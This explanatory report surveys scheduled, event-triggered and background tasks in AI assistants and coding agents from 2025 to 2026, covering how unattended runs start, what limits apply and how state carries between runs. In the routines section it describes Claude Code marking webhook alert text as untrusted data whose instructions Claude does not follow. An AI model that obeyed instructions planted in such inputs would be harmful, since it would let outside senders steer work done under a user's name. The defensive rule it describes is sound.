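# Scheduled and background tasks in AI assistants and coding agents: what keeps running after the user leaves, and how often

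## What it means for an AI product to run unattended

Since 2025, several makers of AI assistants and coding agents have added features that let their products work while the user is away. A person can ask a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for a briefing every morning, or assign a bug to a coding agent (an AI model that can read and change a program's files and run commands) and come back later for the result. These jobs can start when a person presses a button, at a scheduled time, or after an event such as an incoming email. In the last two cases, there may be nobody present from start to finish.

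A developer who wants one bug fixed every night can give the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer writes a short prompt telling Claude to take the top bug from Linear, a service where teams track their work, try to fix it, and hand over the result as a draft. The developer schedules the prompt for 2 a.m. and goes home. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) gives almost exactly this example.

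At 2 a.m. or some minutes later, a machine in the cloud copies the project's code and opens a new session, which is one continuous working context with its own conversation history. Anthropic warns that jobs set for exactly the hour can start late. The session begins with the saved prompt as Claude's assignment. Claude reads the bug report through a connector, a link that lets the AI read from or write to an outside service. Then it searches the code, edits files and runs tests. Each such action, whether a command or a message, is a tool call. If Claude finds a fix, it stops after opening a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can review before anyone merges it into the main code.

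That whole execution, from its start until the AI stops working, is a run. The same prompt will start another run tomorrow night, in another session. A saved prompt that stays in force like this is a standing instruction. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, shows the changes under the developer's name, although the developer was asleep when Claude made them.

In a conversation with an AI, a turn is the work the AI does from one human message until it stops. A session at the keyboard is usually a series of turns, with a person reading and replying in between. The 2 a.m. run contains no human message unless the developer opens the session in the morning and continues the conversation.

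### Who counts as absent

A run is unattended when no one is watching it or available to answer the AI. It is attended if someone is following the log without typing, or is busy with email but would notice a question from the AI and could reply.

The definition therefore applies to individual runs rather than whole products. For scheduled tasks on a user's own computer, Anthropic advises pressing "Run now" after creating the task, watching for permission requests, and choosing "always allow" for each one so that later runs do not stall. The user attends this trial run, but the next run of the same prompt may be unattended.

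If a developer gets a phone notification from a run while at dinner, whether the run counts as unattended depends on what the notification is for. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks, which check for a change and notify the user when a relevant one occurs. A notification that a parcel has arrived reports a result, and the run that produced it was unattended. If the notification instead contains a question that the user can answer from the phone while the run is still open, the user is available and the run is attended.

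It is less clear whether a ten-minute job in another browser tab runs unattended. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a cloud coding agent that works on tasks for 1 to 30 minutes, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, gave the wait as about eight to ten minutes. At launch, users could watch the agent's progress in real time but could not redirect it while it worked. If a user spent those minutes in another tab, the run was unattended even though they were still at the computer, because they were neither watching the agent nor able to answer it.

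Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025) introduced a similar agent for the company's code editor in the same month, but the user could send a follow-up or take over at any point. By the definition, the same person in the same chair would have counted as available, provided they would have noticed a question. This makes the definition difficult to apply in practice, because whether a run was unattended depends partly on where a person was and what they would have noticed, and a product's records are likely to be poor evidence of either.

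Some runs stop partway and wait for the user. In ChatGPT, an action that sends a message or changes data in an outside service may need approval, and OpenAI pauses the task until the user reviews it. It seems most sensible to call such a run unattended until the user answers, and attended afterwards for as long as the user stays. If the AI works from 2:00 to 2:10, asks for permission and gets its answer at 9:00, nobody was there for the ten minutes of work or for most of the wait. If no answer ever comes, the whole run was unattended.

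### Leaving a run, and never having been there

In a user-started run, a person launches the work by hand, whether or not they stay while it runs. In a typical case from GitHub (2025), a developer assigns an issue (a written-up bug or request) to the company's Copilot agent, which works in the background and tags the developer for review when it has finished. The developer can also follow the agent's steps in GitHub's session logs. *The third era of AI software development* (Truell, 2026) contrasts agents that keep the developer in the loop at every step with cloud agents, which may work for hours after the developer hands over a task and moves on to something else.

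In a trigger-started run, a stored rule launches the work at a set time, or in response to an event or a call from other software. Nobody decides at that moment to start it.

The two differ in how recently somebody thought about the job. A developer who assigns a bug to an agent has presumably looked at that bug and judged it worth an attempt. The developer with the nightly task made one decision, perhaps months ago, and may never have seen the bug that Claude will pick tonight. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude carries out the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt is not live user input and cannot serve as approval or consent for actions during the run.

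When someone hands over a bug by hand, one decision produces one run. A nightly task produces 365 runs a year from a single decision, so a total that counts both kinds of run is a poor measure of how often people choose to delegate.

Whether a run is trigger-started or user-started depends on what started it, not on whether the task recurs. A task that a user schedules to run once next Monday is trigger-started, while pressing "Run now" on a nightly task produces a user-started run. People can also set off a trigger-started run without meaning to, as when a colleague opens a pull request and a stored rule sends Claude to review it. Somebody may still be watching a trigger-started run, because when other software starts a Claude run, it receives a link where a person can watch the work in real time.

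A person can start a job that then continues without them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* describes a racing game that Codex built from one initial user prompt, working through more than 7 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI then kept the agent going with prompts picked at random from a list of ten generic ones, so nobody had to look at the unfinished game to choose the next instruction.

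### The difference from a timed script

Unix computers have long had cron, a program that runs a given command at given times. AI products schedule tasks in much the same way, but the schedule now starts an AI agent. Developers were already using cron to start Claude Code before Anthropic built scheduling into the product, and Anthropic still accepts custom schedules in cron's notation, in which "0 9 * * 1-5" means 9 a.m. on weekdays.

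An ordinary timed script is a list of commands written in advance. It can branch only in ways its author thought of, and a competent reader can work out from the code what it will do under given conditions. A script could fetch the top ticket from Linear at 2 a.m., but it could not contain the fix, because the developer wrote it before anyone knew what the bug would be.

A scheduled AI task stores an instruction in ordinary language and leaves most of the steps to the model, which works them out again on every run. *Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, 2026) describes several that Cursor uses on its own code. When PagerDuty, an alerting service, reports an incident, one agent investigates the logs, looks for recent code changes that might explain the problem, and messages the on-call engineers with a proposed fix. Another reviews newly merged code every morning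 and writes tests for the parts that need them. A fixed list of commands couldn't do either job, because the useful next step depends on what the last one found. Cursor's agents also have a memory tool that lets them draw on past runs, so the same prompt can lead to different work after a month of use.

Some parts of an AI run are fixed. In the 2 a.m. case, the service makes a fresh copy of the code each night and can reuse the saved result of a setup script that installs the tools the task needs. But the developer has specified only the desired result, not the steps between this setup and the pull request.

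The drawback is that a developer cannot tell from the prompt which commands a run will execute. Anthropic tells users that the prompt must be self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. "Succeeded" in the task's history means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so the developer has to open the run and read its transcript to learn whether Claude fixed the bug. A script can also exit without an error and have done nothing useful, but the developer at least knows which steps it was supposed to take.

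Even timing rules can end up in the prompt. A local task set for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. For a scheduled review, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence that tells Claude to skip the review after 5 p.m. and summarise what was missed. Unlike a time check written in a script's code, this safeguard works only if the model follows the instruction.

### Three families of feature, 2025 to 2026

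The products fall into three families. Scheduled tasks in chat assistants send reminders and daily briefings and watch for changes. Recurring coding jobs, such as a nightly bug fix, start a coding agent at a set time or in response to an event. Cloud agents and background sessions take one-off tasks that a person hands over before leaving. The main product of this kind is the cloud coding agent, which works on a copy of a code repository (a project's stored files and their history) on a remote machine and returns proposed changes.

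Product names don't reliably show which family a product belongs to. Anthropic has renamed its routines "scheduled tasks", which is also OpenAI's name for the ChatGPT feature. OpenAI has used "Codex" for a terminal tool, a cloud agent and a desktop app.

Chat assistants came first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the beta of tasks in ChatGPT, for one-time reminders and recurring actions, to January 14, 2025. Cloud coding agents followed that May. Cursor previewed its Background Agent on May 10, OpenAI launched the Codex cloud agent on May 16, and GitHub put its Copilot coding agent into public preview on May 19. On May 20, Korevec (2025) announced the public beta of Google's Jules in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*. Google had first shown Jules in December 2024.

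Cursor opened its Background Agent to all users a few weeks after previewing it (*Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*). Google's Jules left beta on August 6. That day, in *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, Willison (2025) welcomed the label "asynchronous coding agent" because he thought it was clear enough to be useful, though he finds "agent" alone "infuriatingly vague". On October 20, Anthropic introduced a way to hand coding tasks to Claude from a browser (*Claude Code on the web*, 2025).

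These tools were mostly for runs that users started themselves. Automatic code review was the early exception. Cursor's Bugbot reviewed pull requests without anyone asking each time, and Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma describe it as, in many ways, the company's original automation. OpenAI added automatic reviews to Codex on August 27, 2025. On September 25, it previewed Pulse, a chat feature that researches topics overnight using memory and the user's chat history, then delivers a set of updates once a day.

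General-purpose triggers for coding agents arrived early in 2026. OpenAI launched its Codex app on February 2 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*) with Automations, which run saved instructions on a schedule and queue the results for review. Cursor announced its own Automations on March 5, which run in response to events as well as on schedules, and Anthropic released routines as a research preview on April 14. By September 23, Anthropic had made its browser-based coding product, now called cloud sessions, generally available.

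On September 29, 2026, OpenAI released several such features. Codex Cloud lets coding tasks continue while the user's computer is asleep, and automations can now start when something changes in a connected app. OpenAI also introduced dots, always-on agents that don't fit neatly into any of the three families. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and defines what it may do on its own. The dot then keeps working on a cloud computer between conversations. On October 28, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots, and a dot can also text the user first.

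## Scheduled, monitoring and event-triggered tasks in chat assistants

A user usually sets up a scheduled task in a chat assistant by typing what they want and when they want it into a conversation. The assistant saves the request as a standing instruction. This section uses ChatGPT as a detailed example because it offers tasks that repeat, tasks that watch for a change and tasks that react to an event.

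### From a typed request to a stored result

OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* gives the example of a daily meeting brief. The user connects Gmail and Google Calendar, then opens a chat in Work, the part of ChatGPT that produces documents and acts in connected apps. They ask for a short brief on each of that day's meetings, covering the client's priorities, decisions, risks and next steps, with links to the original emails. The user is still present at this stage and can ask for changes until the briefs look right.

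The user then sends a second message in the same chat, asking ChatGPT to repeat the work every weekday at 9 a.m., using that day's meetings and the latest relevant emails, and to return the briefs "without sending messages or changing events". ChatGPT turns this message into a scheduled task. In Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, a reviewer set up a daily stock-price check, and a small tile appeared in the conversation with the task's name, its frequency and a switch to pause it. The reviewer moved the check from 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. by replying in the chat.

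OpenAI's example includes two sensible precautions. The trial run lets the user see at least one acceptable result before they stop watching. The last clause of the prompt limits the task to reading, so ChatGPT should have no reason to stop at 9 a.m. and wait for approval. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* likewise advises users to give unattended runs prompts that only summarise or monitor, and to review any prompt that sends or modifies something before authorising those actions in advance.

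ChatGPT needs to store very little for each task: a title, instructions, a schedule, a time zone and possibly a chosen model. The emails and calendar entries stay in Gmail and Google Calendar, and ChatGPT fetches the current ones on each run, so the same saved prompt produces a different brief each day.

The task normally runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user can close their laptop. If it needs files on a particular computer, or a skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job) saved only there, the user must leave that computer on with the desktop app running. If the user creates a task inside a project, which groups related chats and files in ChatGPT, a cloud run of that task cannot read the project's files.

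When a run finishes, ChatGPT can send a push notification, an email or both. The user can also open the Scheduled page, which lists upcoming tasks and completed runs, and select a task to see its latest result and run history. In Android Authority's test, each morning's news summary also appeared in the conversation where the reviewer had created the task, so the reviewer scrolled up to find earlier summaries.

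### Repeating, watching and reacting

The meeting brief is a recurring task, so ChatGPT runs the same prompt at set times and returns a result each time. A user can also schedule a prompt to run once, for a reminder or a job that has to wait until next week.

A monitoring task notifies the user only when it finds a relevant change. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT turns the request "Let me know when my package is delivered" into a task labeled "Package Delivery Watch" that checks the user's Gmail every hour. ChatGPT can use information from previous runs. It needs some record of this kind to tell new developments from those it has already reported.

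A monitoring task can also have an end condition, a stated fact that permanently stops the task once it becomes true. For the parcel, the obvious end condition is delivery. A morning news briefing has no such condition because there is always more news, so it runs until a date the user has set or until something else stops it.

A monitoring task runs on a schedule even though it may notify the user only once, so the number of notifications is a poor measure of the number of runs. An hourly check on a parcel that takes three days to arrive will run about 72 times to produce one useful message. OpenAI warns that a completed task in an ordinary chat can use up part of the plan's allowance even when ChatGPT posts no update, because the model has still done the work.

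An event-triggered task avoids repeated checks by relying on a webhook, an automatic message that one online service sends to another when something happens. In Work, the user describes the event and the response, then reviews the Trigger, Condition and Prompt fields. In Gmail, the trigger is a new message, which the user can filter by sender or subject. In Slack, a workplace chat service, it is a new message in a channel to which someone has added @ChatGPT. GitHub tasks respond to activity on pull requests. OpenAI suggests, for example, having ChatGPT draft next steps whenever a client shares feedback in Slack.

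Often a user could choose either approach. Someone waiting for an email from a landlord could have ChatGPT check Gmail every hour, which would mean 24 runs a day and a delay of up to an hour. An event-triggered task would run only when the landlord wrote. But with event triggers, other people determine how often the task runs. In a busy Slack channel that could be very often, which is presumably why OpenAI may group several events together and caps the total.

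### The limits now in force

OpenAI limits how many tasks a user can have active at once. Free accounts and Go, the basic subscription, allow three. Plus allows five, Business and Edu allow 10, and Pro and Enterprise allow 15. A user who reaches the limit has to pause or delete a task, or wait for one to finish, before starting another.

How often each task can run also depends on the plan. Eligible paid plans let recurring tasks run at exact times, up to once an hour. Free users get at most one run a day per task, in a broad window such as the morning or afternoon. A free user with three daily tasks would get three runs a day, while a Pro subscriber with 15 hourly tasks would get 360.

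Free and Go accounts cannot create event-triggered tasks. On plans that include them, all of a user's event-triggered tasks together can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. The daily limit adds no real restriction, because 30 runs an hour for 24 hours is 720.

These limits allow one person to generate hundreds of runs a day without typing anything. They don't measure typical use, and someone who reads one briefing each morning will stay far below them.

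### From the 2025 beta to the Scheduled page

The January 2025 beta was a much simpler feature. Android Authority (2025) reported that Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could find it under the option "GPT-4o with scheduled tasks", and that each could have up to 10 active tasks. The limit has since risen for Pro and halved for Plus.

Pulse, the overnight research feature that OpenAI previewed that September, did not need a prompt from the user. On June 17, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring Pulse and gave Pro users 14 more days with it. Users who wanted to keep getting daily updates could ask ChatGPT to schedule a briefing based on their interests and past chats.

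The scheduled briefing may closely resemble Pulse's, but the user has to ask for it and can then read, edit or delete the instruction that produces it. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT, however, may still create a weekly finance update that the user did not request.

OpenAI launched the Scheduled page on the day it announced the end of Pulse. The page, reachable from the sidebar, listed every active task. The feature needed more publicity. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) admits that its writer had never thought of asking the chatbot to do something later. The update also let monitoring tasks search the web and check connected apps. OpenAI said all tasks had become faster and more reliable, but gave no figures.

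On August 25, 2026, OpenAI opened scheduled tasks to free accounts, nineteen months after launching them as a beta for paying subscribers. It also added the Gmail, Slack and GitHub triggers for paying users. Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* also noted that users could share their tasks, which gives the recipient a separate copy to schedule.

### Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Claude Cowork

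Google's Gemini assistant has two scheduling features. Citron (2025) announced one of them, scheduled actions, on June 6, 2025. Scheduled actions run ordinary chat prompts at set times, and one suggested use was getting five blog ideas every Monday. 9to5Google reported that users can have up to 10 active actions and that each prompt runs within an hour of the selected time. On personal accounts, scheduled actions require AI Pro or AI Ultra, Google's two higher subscriptions, according to Android Authority.

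The other is part of Gemini Spark, an agent that can do longer tasks using connected apps and a browser. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three types of schedule. Time-based schedules run hourly to yearly, Gmail monitors run when an email matching a filter arrives, and topic monitors respond to developments in areas like news, sport or local events. For example, a user could ask Spark to watch for new food pop-ups in their city, email the details and suggest a time to go.

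Companies use these terms differently. A Gmail monitor, as Google calls it, is an event-triggered task in OpenAI's terms, because an incoming email starts it. OpenAI's monitoring task for a parcel, by contrast, checks the inbox every hour whether or not anything has arrived.

Microsoft also splits scheduling between two products. Copilot Chat can repeat a saved prompt. Microsoft's *Updates to Scheduled Prompts in Copilot Chat* suggests a Friday review of meetings, email and Teams (the company's workplace chat service) that separates what the user owes others from what others owe the user. Microsoft is now renaming these scheduled prompts "scheduled tasks". According to its guidance for administrators, they rely on Power Platform, Microsoft's online service for automating business processes.

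Copilot Cowork is for jobs with several steps, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* says it can work for minutes to hours. It accepts recurring prompts and can also react to events. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's release blog for the product, gives the example of a user being mentioned in a channel for technical incidents. Cowork reads the thread, looks for the likely cause in tickets, logs and recent software changes, and drafts a status update. By default, it leaves such drafts for the user to approve.

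Perplexity offers scheduling in an agent called Computer. Perplexity's *Scheduled Tasks in Computer* says that most tasks run "in the background", with a fresh agent that has no access to earlier conversation. Others run "attended", for example when Computer has to produce a PDF or fill in a web form. "Attended" means that the agent has the conversation's context or a larger set of tools, and the user doesn't need to be watching.

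Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with the same technology. When Anthropic first added scheduling, TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks* reported that tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake with the Claude app open. If the computer was asleep, Claude skipped the scheduled run and ran the task later.

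Anthropic has since moved this work to its own servers. An earlier version of its help page said that tasks created before October 6, 2026 would stay on the user's computer if they already ran there. *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* now says that tasks created on a computer move to the cloud automatically on individual plans, and on organisations' plans with cloud working turned on. A task still needs the user's computer if they pick a local folder for it.

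| Product | What can start a task | Main limits | Access to apps | Where the run happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | A set time; Gmail or Slack messages; GitHub pull request activity | 3 to 15 active tasks; hourly at most; 30 event-triggered runs an hour | Supported apps that the user has connected | OpenAI's servers, or the user's computer for local files |
| Google's Gemini Spark | A set time; an email that matches a filter; developments on a topic | 50 active schedules; 15 tasks running at once; hourly at most | Google Workspace, Search, Photos and YouTube; several outside apps | A remote computer and browser, or the user's own Chrome |
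| Microsoft's Copilot Chat | A set time | Requires a Copilot licence; no cap on tasks given | Email, calendar, meetings and Teams | Microsoft's cloud |
| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | A set time; Teams messages, Outlook email or meetings | Charges by use; administrators can set spending limits | Whatever the user can already open in Microsoft 365, plus plugins | Microsoft's cloud, with some web tasks in the user's own Edge browser |
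| Perplexity's Computer | A set time | 15 tasks per conversation; hourly at most; each run costs credits | Linked services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce | Perplexity's cloud |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | A set time | Hourly at most; paid plans only; no cap on tasks given | Connectors, plugins and files saved to the user's Claude account | Anthropic's servers, or the user's computer for a local folder |

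Perplexity suggests checking Gmail every hour for replies from investors. This does much of what an email trigger would, but it responds later and takes many more runs. An hour's delay hardly matters for most purposes, but it would matter to someone trying to buy concert tickets, and Google tells users not to rely on Spark's monitors for that. Microsoft makes a stronger claim than Google, promising in its release blog that Copilot Cowork will catch messages "the instant they land".

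Scheduled tasks also don't always run on time, or at all. Google describes Spark's run times as approximate and warns of delays when many people are using Gemini. Spark will not run a scheduled task if the user has used up their allowance or already has 15 tasks running. Some of a user's tasks could therefore be skipped if they scheduled 20 long ones for 8 a.m., even though the limit is 50 schedules. Perplexity skips a run when the account is out of credits, then retries it a few times.

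Where each run keeps its working context also affects how a task behaves over months. Claude Cowork opens a new session for each run, and Perplexity's background tasks start with a fresh agent. This makes a muddled run less likely to affect the next one, but the saved prompt has to contain or point to everything the agent needs. In Android Authority's test, ChatGPT instead kept adding to the conversation in which the user had created the task. Later runs therefore have more material to draw on, but the older material can also interfere with them.

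### A week of testing

Android Authority's reviewer used ChatGPT's scheduled tasks for about a week after the June 2026 update. The most conventional task was a 7 a.m. weekday news briefing with five world and five technology stories, each summarised in two paragraphs with a link. It arrived as a notification the next morning in the requested format, and ChatGPT had left out articles from the previous week.

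On Mondays, ChatGPT gave the reviewer a French lesson and marked the answers in the same conversation. The next lesson focused on what the reviewer had found difficult in the first. A twice-weekly grocery reminder included a check of the weather forecast, and ChatGPT added a warning about high winds when monsoon showers arrived, whereas an ordinary calendar alert would have repeated the same text.

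The reviewer also asked ChatGPT to watch a software project on GitHub for critical security updates. ChatGPT sent nothing until the fifth day, when the developers released a major security patch. It then alerted the reviewer and explained the vulnerabilities and how to install the fix.

Nearly all the shortcomings the reviewer listed were restrictions built into the product. The reviewer found the cap on active tasks the most frustrating and reached it within minutes. Tasks couldn't read documents uploaded to a project or use custom GPTs, the specialised versions of ChatGPT that users can build, which OpenAI now plans to retire. Hourly checks were too slow for monitoring server failures or share prices. OpenAI has since resolved one of the reviewer's complaints by letting free accounts schedule tasks, but tasks still can't read project files.

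The review also warns of "context drift", in which the conversation grows so long that the model loses track of its original instructions. This is plausible for a task that keeps adding to one conversation, but a week is too short to show it, since the French task would have run about twice and the news briefing about five times.

The review gives two conflicting accounts of the GitHub test, which looks like its most impressive result. It first says that ChatGPT stayed silent because the developers had not released any new code. It then says that ChatGPT, when asked about the silence, replied that there had been minor patches that did not merit a notification. If ChatGPT's explanation was right, the model had been deciding which security changes were worth mentioning, and the reviewer took its word that these were not. A user who receives no alert likewise cannot tell whether there was nothing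 to report or ChatGPT missed something without opening the run history or checking the project.

The reviewer reported no missed or mistimed runs. In an earlier test, Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day*, the writer asked for a coffee break reminder and received it by email at 3 a.m., 12 hours off. ChatGPT also overwrote a daily "self-care" task with a dental appointment. The later test fits OpenAI's claim that the June update made tasks more reliable, but one person's week with a handful of tasks is far too little to estimate how often they fail.

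## Recurring coding jobs started by a clock or an event

A recurring coding job usually produces a proposed change to a program, whereas a chat assistant's scheduled task usually produces a message to the user. The coding agent therefore needs a copy of the code, tools for running it and somewhere to leave the result. Claude Code's routines, the feature behind the 2 a.m. bug fix, combine these with a saved prompt. Anthropic has renamed the feature, but its web address still uses "routine", which is harder than the new name to confuse with the tasks that Claude Code schedules on a user's own computer.

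### What a routine contains

A routine consists of a prompt, one or more code repositories, a cloud environment and a set of connectors. The environment determines which internet sites a run can reach and includes any setup script. Anthropic adds a connector for every service the user has connected to Claude unless the user removes it, so a developer who once connected an email account for another purpose could unintentionally give a nightly bug-fixing job access to it.

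A routine can start in three ways, and a single routine can use all three. A schedule can start it repeatedly, at most once an hour, or once at a chosen time, after which the routine turns off.

Other software can also start a routine by sending a request with a secret token to the routine's web address. A monitoring service might do this when errors pass a threshold, and include the text of the alert. Claude Code labels that text as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. The prompt therefore has to mention the alert explicitly, or Claude will treat it as background. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, each successful request creates a new session. If the monitoring service sends the same alert twice, two sessions will investigate it.

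The third kind of trigger is an event on GitHub, such as a new pull request or a published release. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* lists filters for pull requests, including author, title, labels and merge status. A team could use these to send a specialised reviewer only the changes to its login code.

### One run, from trigger to pull request

A monitoring service that detects a surge of errors can send a request to a routine. Anthropic's servers then create a session and return a link to it without waiting for Claude to finish. They also copy each of the routine's repositories from GitHub, normally from the default branch, the main line of the code.

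Claude receives the saved prompt and the alert text. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the part of the program that failed and looks for recent changes that might explain the failure. It writes a fix and pushes it to a new branch (a separate line of changes). The branch's name begins with "claude/" unless the prompt specifies another branch. Claude then opens a draft pull request with a link to the alert, and the engineer on call reviews it.

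The branch and the pull request stay on GitHub after Claude stops. The session stays in the user's account, where the user can read what Claude did or continue the conversation. But the next run starts from another fresh copy of the code, so it won't include any edits that Claude didn't push.

### Two merged pull requests in the library port

In Anthropic's "library port" example, a company maintains the same software library in two programming languages (Python and Go in the launch post). Whenever someone merges a pull request into one version, a routine translates the change and opens a matching pull request in the other. The trigger is a closed pull request, with a filter to exclude rejected ones, which GitHub also counts as closed.

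Suppose that on Monday a developer merges a Python change that makes the library retry failed requests. The merge starts a run in which Claude writes the Go equivalent and opens a pull request in the Go repository. On Tuesday the developer merges a second Python change, which limits the number of retries. That merge starts another run in a new session.

On Tuesday, Claude has no access to Monday's conversation. It has the same saved prompt, the new Python pull request and fresh copies of the repositories. If someone has merged Monday's Go pull request, the Go library now contains the retry code. Claude will find it as it would any other code, and adding the limit should then be easy.

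If Monday's pull request is still waiting for review, the Go copy has no retries to limit. Claude may write the retry code again, leaving the reviewer with two competing versions. It could also find Monday's work among the open pull requests on GitHub and build on it. The developer can make this more likely by telling Claude in the saved prompt to check for unfinished ports first.

A reviewer's objections can get lost in the same way. If the reviewer rejected Monday's version because the Go library should handle retries differently, Claude may well repeat the mistake on Tuesday unless it reads the reviewer's comment or someone adds the lesson to the prompt or the repository. Carried state is information from earlier runs that later runs can read, and in this example all of it is on GitHub.

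The order in which the developer lists the repositories also affects which version of the code Claude starts from. If the Python library comes first, Claude starts from the last commit (saved change) in the Python pull request, which may lack changes that colleagues merged into the default branch while the pull request was open. If the Go library comes first, Claude starts from the default branch of both repositories.

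In April, Anthropic said that Claude would keep one session for each pull request and feed later comments and test failures into it. According to the company's current documentation, however, Claude Code starts a separate session for every GitHub event. Routines in a project (Anthropic's feature for coordinating several cloud sessions) are an exception, because a run can continue an existing thread. Keeping one session per pull request wouldn't have helped with the library port anyway, because Monday's and Tuesday's changes came from different pull requests.

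### Current limits on routines

Routines are still a research preview, and Anthropic has changed their limits since April. At launch, Anthropic allowed 5 runs a day on its Pro plan, 15 on Max and 25 on Team and Enterprise, and users could pay for more. It has since replaced the daily limits with hourly limits on each way of starting a run.

Anthropic limits web requests to 30 starts an hour for each routine, including presses of "Run now", and 100 an hour across an account. An account that reached the hourly limit all day would start 2,400 runs. Few users are likely to come close, because routines draw on the same subscription allowance as ordinary Claude Code sessions. Organisations can pay to exceed the subscription allowance, but not the hourly limits.

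GitHub events have hourly caps too, and Anthropic drops any events above them. A burst of merges could leave some Python changes without a Go version, and the next run might not catch them. A nightly trigger with a prompt telling Claude to compare the two libraries for missing changes would be a sensible precaution.

### Loops in a session and tasks on the user's computer

Routines can't run on a schedule more than once an hour, which is too infrequent for jobs like watching a software release that should finish in twenty minutes. For these, Claude Code's /loop command repeats a prompt inside an open session. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* gives the example of checking a release every five minutes. Each time the prompt is due, Claude Code adds it to the existing conversation, or waits if Claude is busy.

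A trigger starts each repetition, but all of them run in the same session, so Claude can see what it found five minutes earlier. A routine's next run could see that only if Claude had saved the result somewhere.

If the user doesn't give an interval, Claude chooses one after each repetition, from one minute to an hour. Anthropic says Claude waits less when a build is about to finish and longer when nothing is happening, and can end the loop once the task is complete. If the user leaves out the prompt, Claude continues any unfinished work from the conversation, deals with the current pull request and, if nothing else is pending, looks for bugs or code to simplify.

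A recurring task of this kind expires seven days after the user creates it. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. A loop set to repeat every five minutes would still run about 2,000 times in that week if the session stayed open and Claude was free each time. For longer-lasting recurring work, Anthropic recommends routines or desktop scheduled tasks.

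Desktop scheduled tasks start a new session for every run, as routines normally do, but they work in a folder on the user's own computer. By default, Claude works with the files as they are, including changes the user has not committed to the project's history. A note that one run leaves in the folder will be there for the next, but a run may also edit a file the user is halfway through changing. To avoid this, the user can give each run a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository.

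The scheduling form for desktop tasks allows at most one run an hour, but a user can set a shorter interval by asking Claude to "run the test suite every 30 minutes". A task can change its own schedule or prompt if the user starts the run by hand and approves the change.

### What stops when the laptop closes

These three features behave differently when the user closes the laptop, a session ends or someone deletes the schedule.

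| Event | Routine | Desktop task | Session loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop closes | Runs continue in the cloud | Runs stop until the computer wakes | Runs stop while the computer is asleep |
| The session ends | The next trigger normally opens a new session | The next scheduled time opens a new session | The loop stops, unless the user has moved the session to the background |
| Someone deletes the schedule | No new runs start; branches and pull requests stay on GitHub | No new runs start; old sessions move to the archive, and the prompt file stays on the computer | No new repetitions start; the conversation remains |

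When the computer wakes, the desktop app checks whether each task missed any runs in the previous seven days and, if so, runs only the most recent one. A daily task that missed six days will therefore run once. This is reasonable for a morning briefing, but a task told to review "today's commits" will leave the other days' commits unreviewed.

When a developer resumes a closed session, Claude Code restores fixed-interval loops that have not expired. It doesn't restore loops in which Claude was choosing the interval.

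A routine can run without the user's laptop but needs their GitHub connection. If that connection expires, Claude Code skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the routine off. Pausing the subscription pauses every routine, and the owner of an organisation's account can turn routines off for all its members. Each routine belongs to one person's account and cannot be shared with teammates, so a team that relies on a colleague's library port also depends on that colleague's subscription and GitHub access.

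### Codex automations

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can now start automations after app events as well as on a schedule. It offers a similar choice between starting afresh and continuing a conversation. OpenAI's *Automations* describes standalone automations, which start a fresh run each time and put their findings in an inbox called Triage. Codex automatically archives runs that have nothing to report. Thread automations return to an existing conversation and keep its context.

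A thread automation resembles a Claude Code loop, but OpenAI also suggests it for daily and weekly check-ins. TechRadar's *OpenAI takes major shot at Claude Code with major workplace updates* reported in April 2026 that Codex could schedule future work for itself and resume a long task over days or weeks. If a thread automation handled the library port, checking for merged changes every morning, Codex would still have Monday's conversation on Tuesday, including why it wrote the retry code as it did. As the conversation grew, it would risk the same context drift as a long-running ChatGPT task.

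Standalone runs can influence later work too. One of OpenAI's sample prompts has Codex read the records of the past day's sessions and improve any personal skills (saved instructions for particular jobs) that caused problems. Codex will follow the revised instructions in later sessions that use those skills, even though those sessions don't include the conversation in which it made the changes.

According to OpenAI's documentation, automations tied to a project need the desktop app to be running and the project's files to be on the computer. These requirements may still apply after the launch of Codex Cloud, since VeitB's announcement, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026), describes tasks that a person starts and doesn't mention automations.

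### Cursor automations

Cursor supports a wider range of triggers than Claude Code's routines. Cursor's *Automations* lists events from three code-hosting services (GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket), Slack, Linear, PagerDuty and the error-tracking service Sentry, as well as schedules and web requests. Someone can also start a run by adding a particular emoji to a Slack message. This would let a support team pass a customer's complaint to the agent without opening Cursor, but whoever adds the emoji needs to know what it does.

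Cursor usually won't start a run from a pull request that comes from a fork, a separate copy of the repository that outside contributors often use. It considers running external code with the project's permissions unsafe. It allows runs once the pull request has been merged, so a library port would still work for outside contributions.

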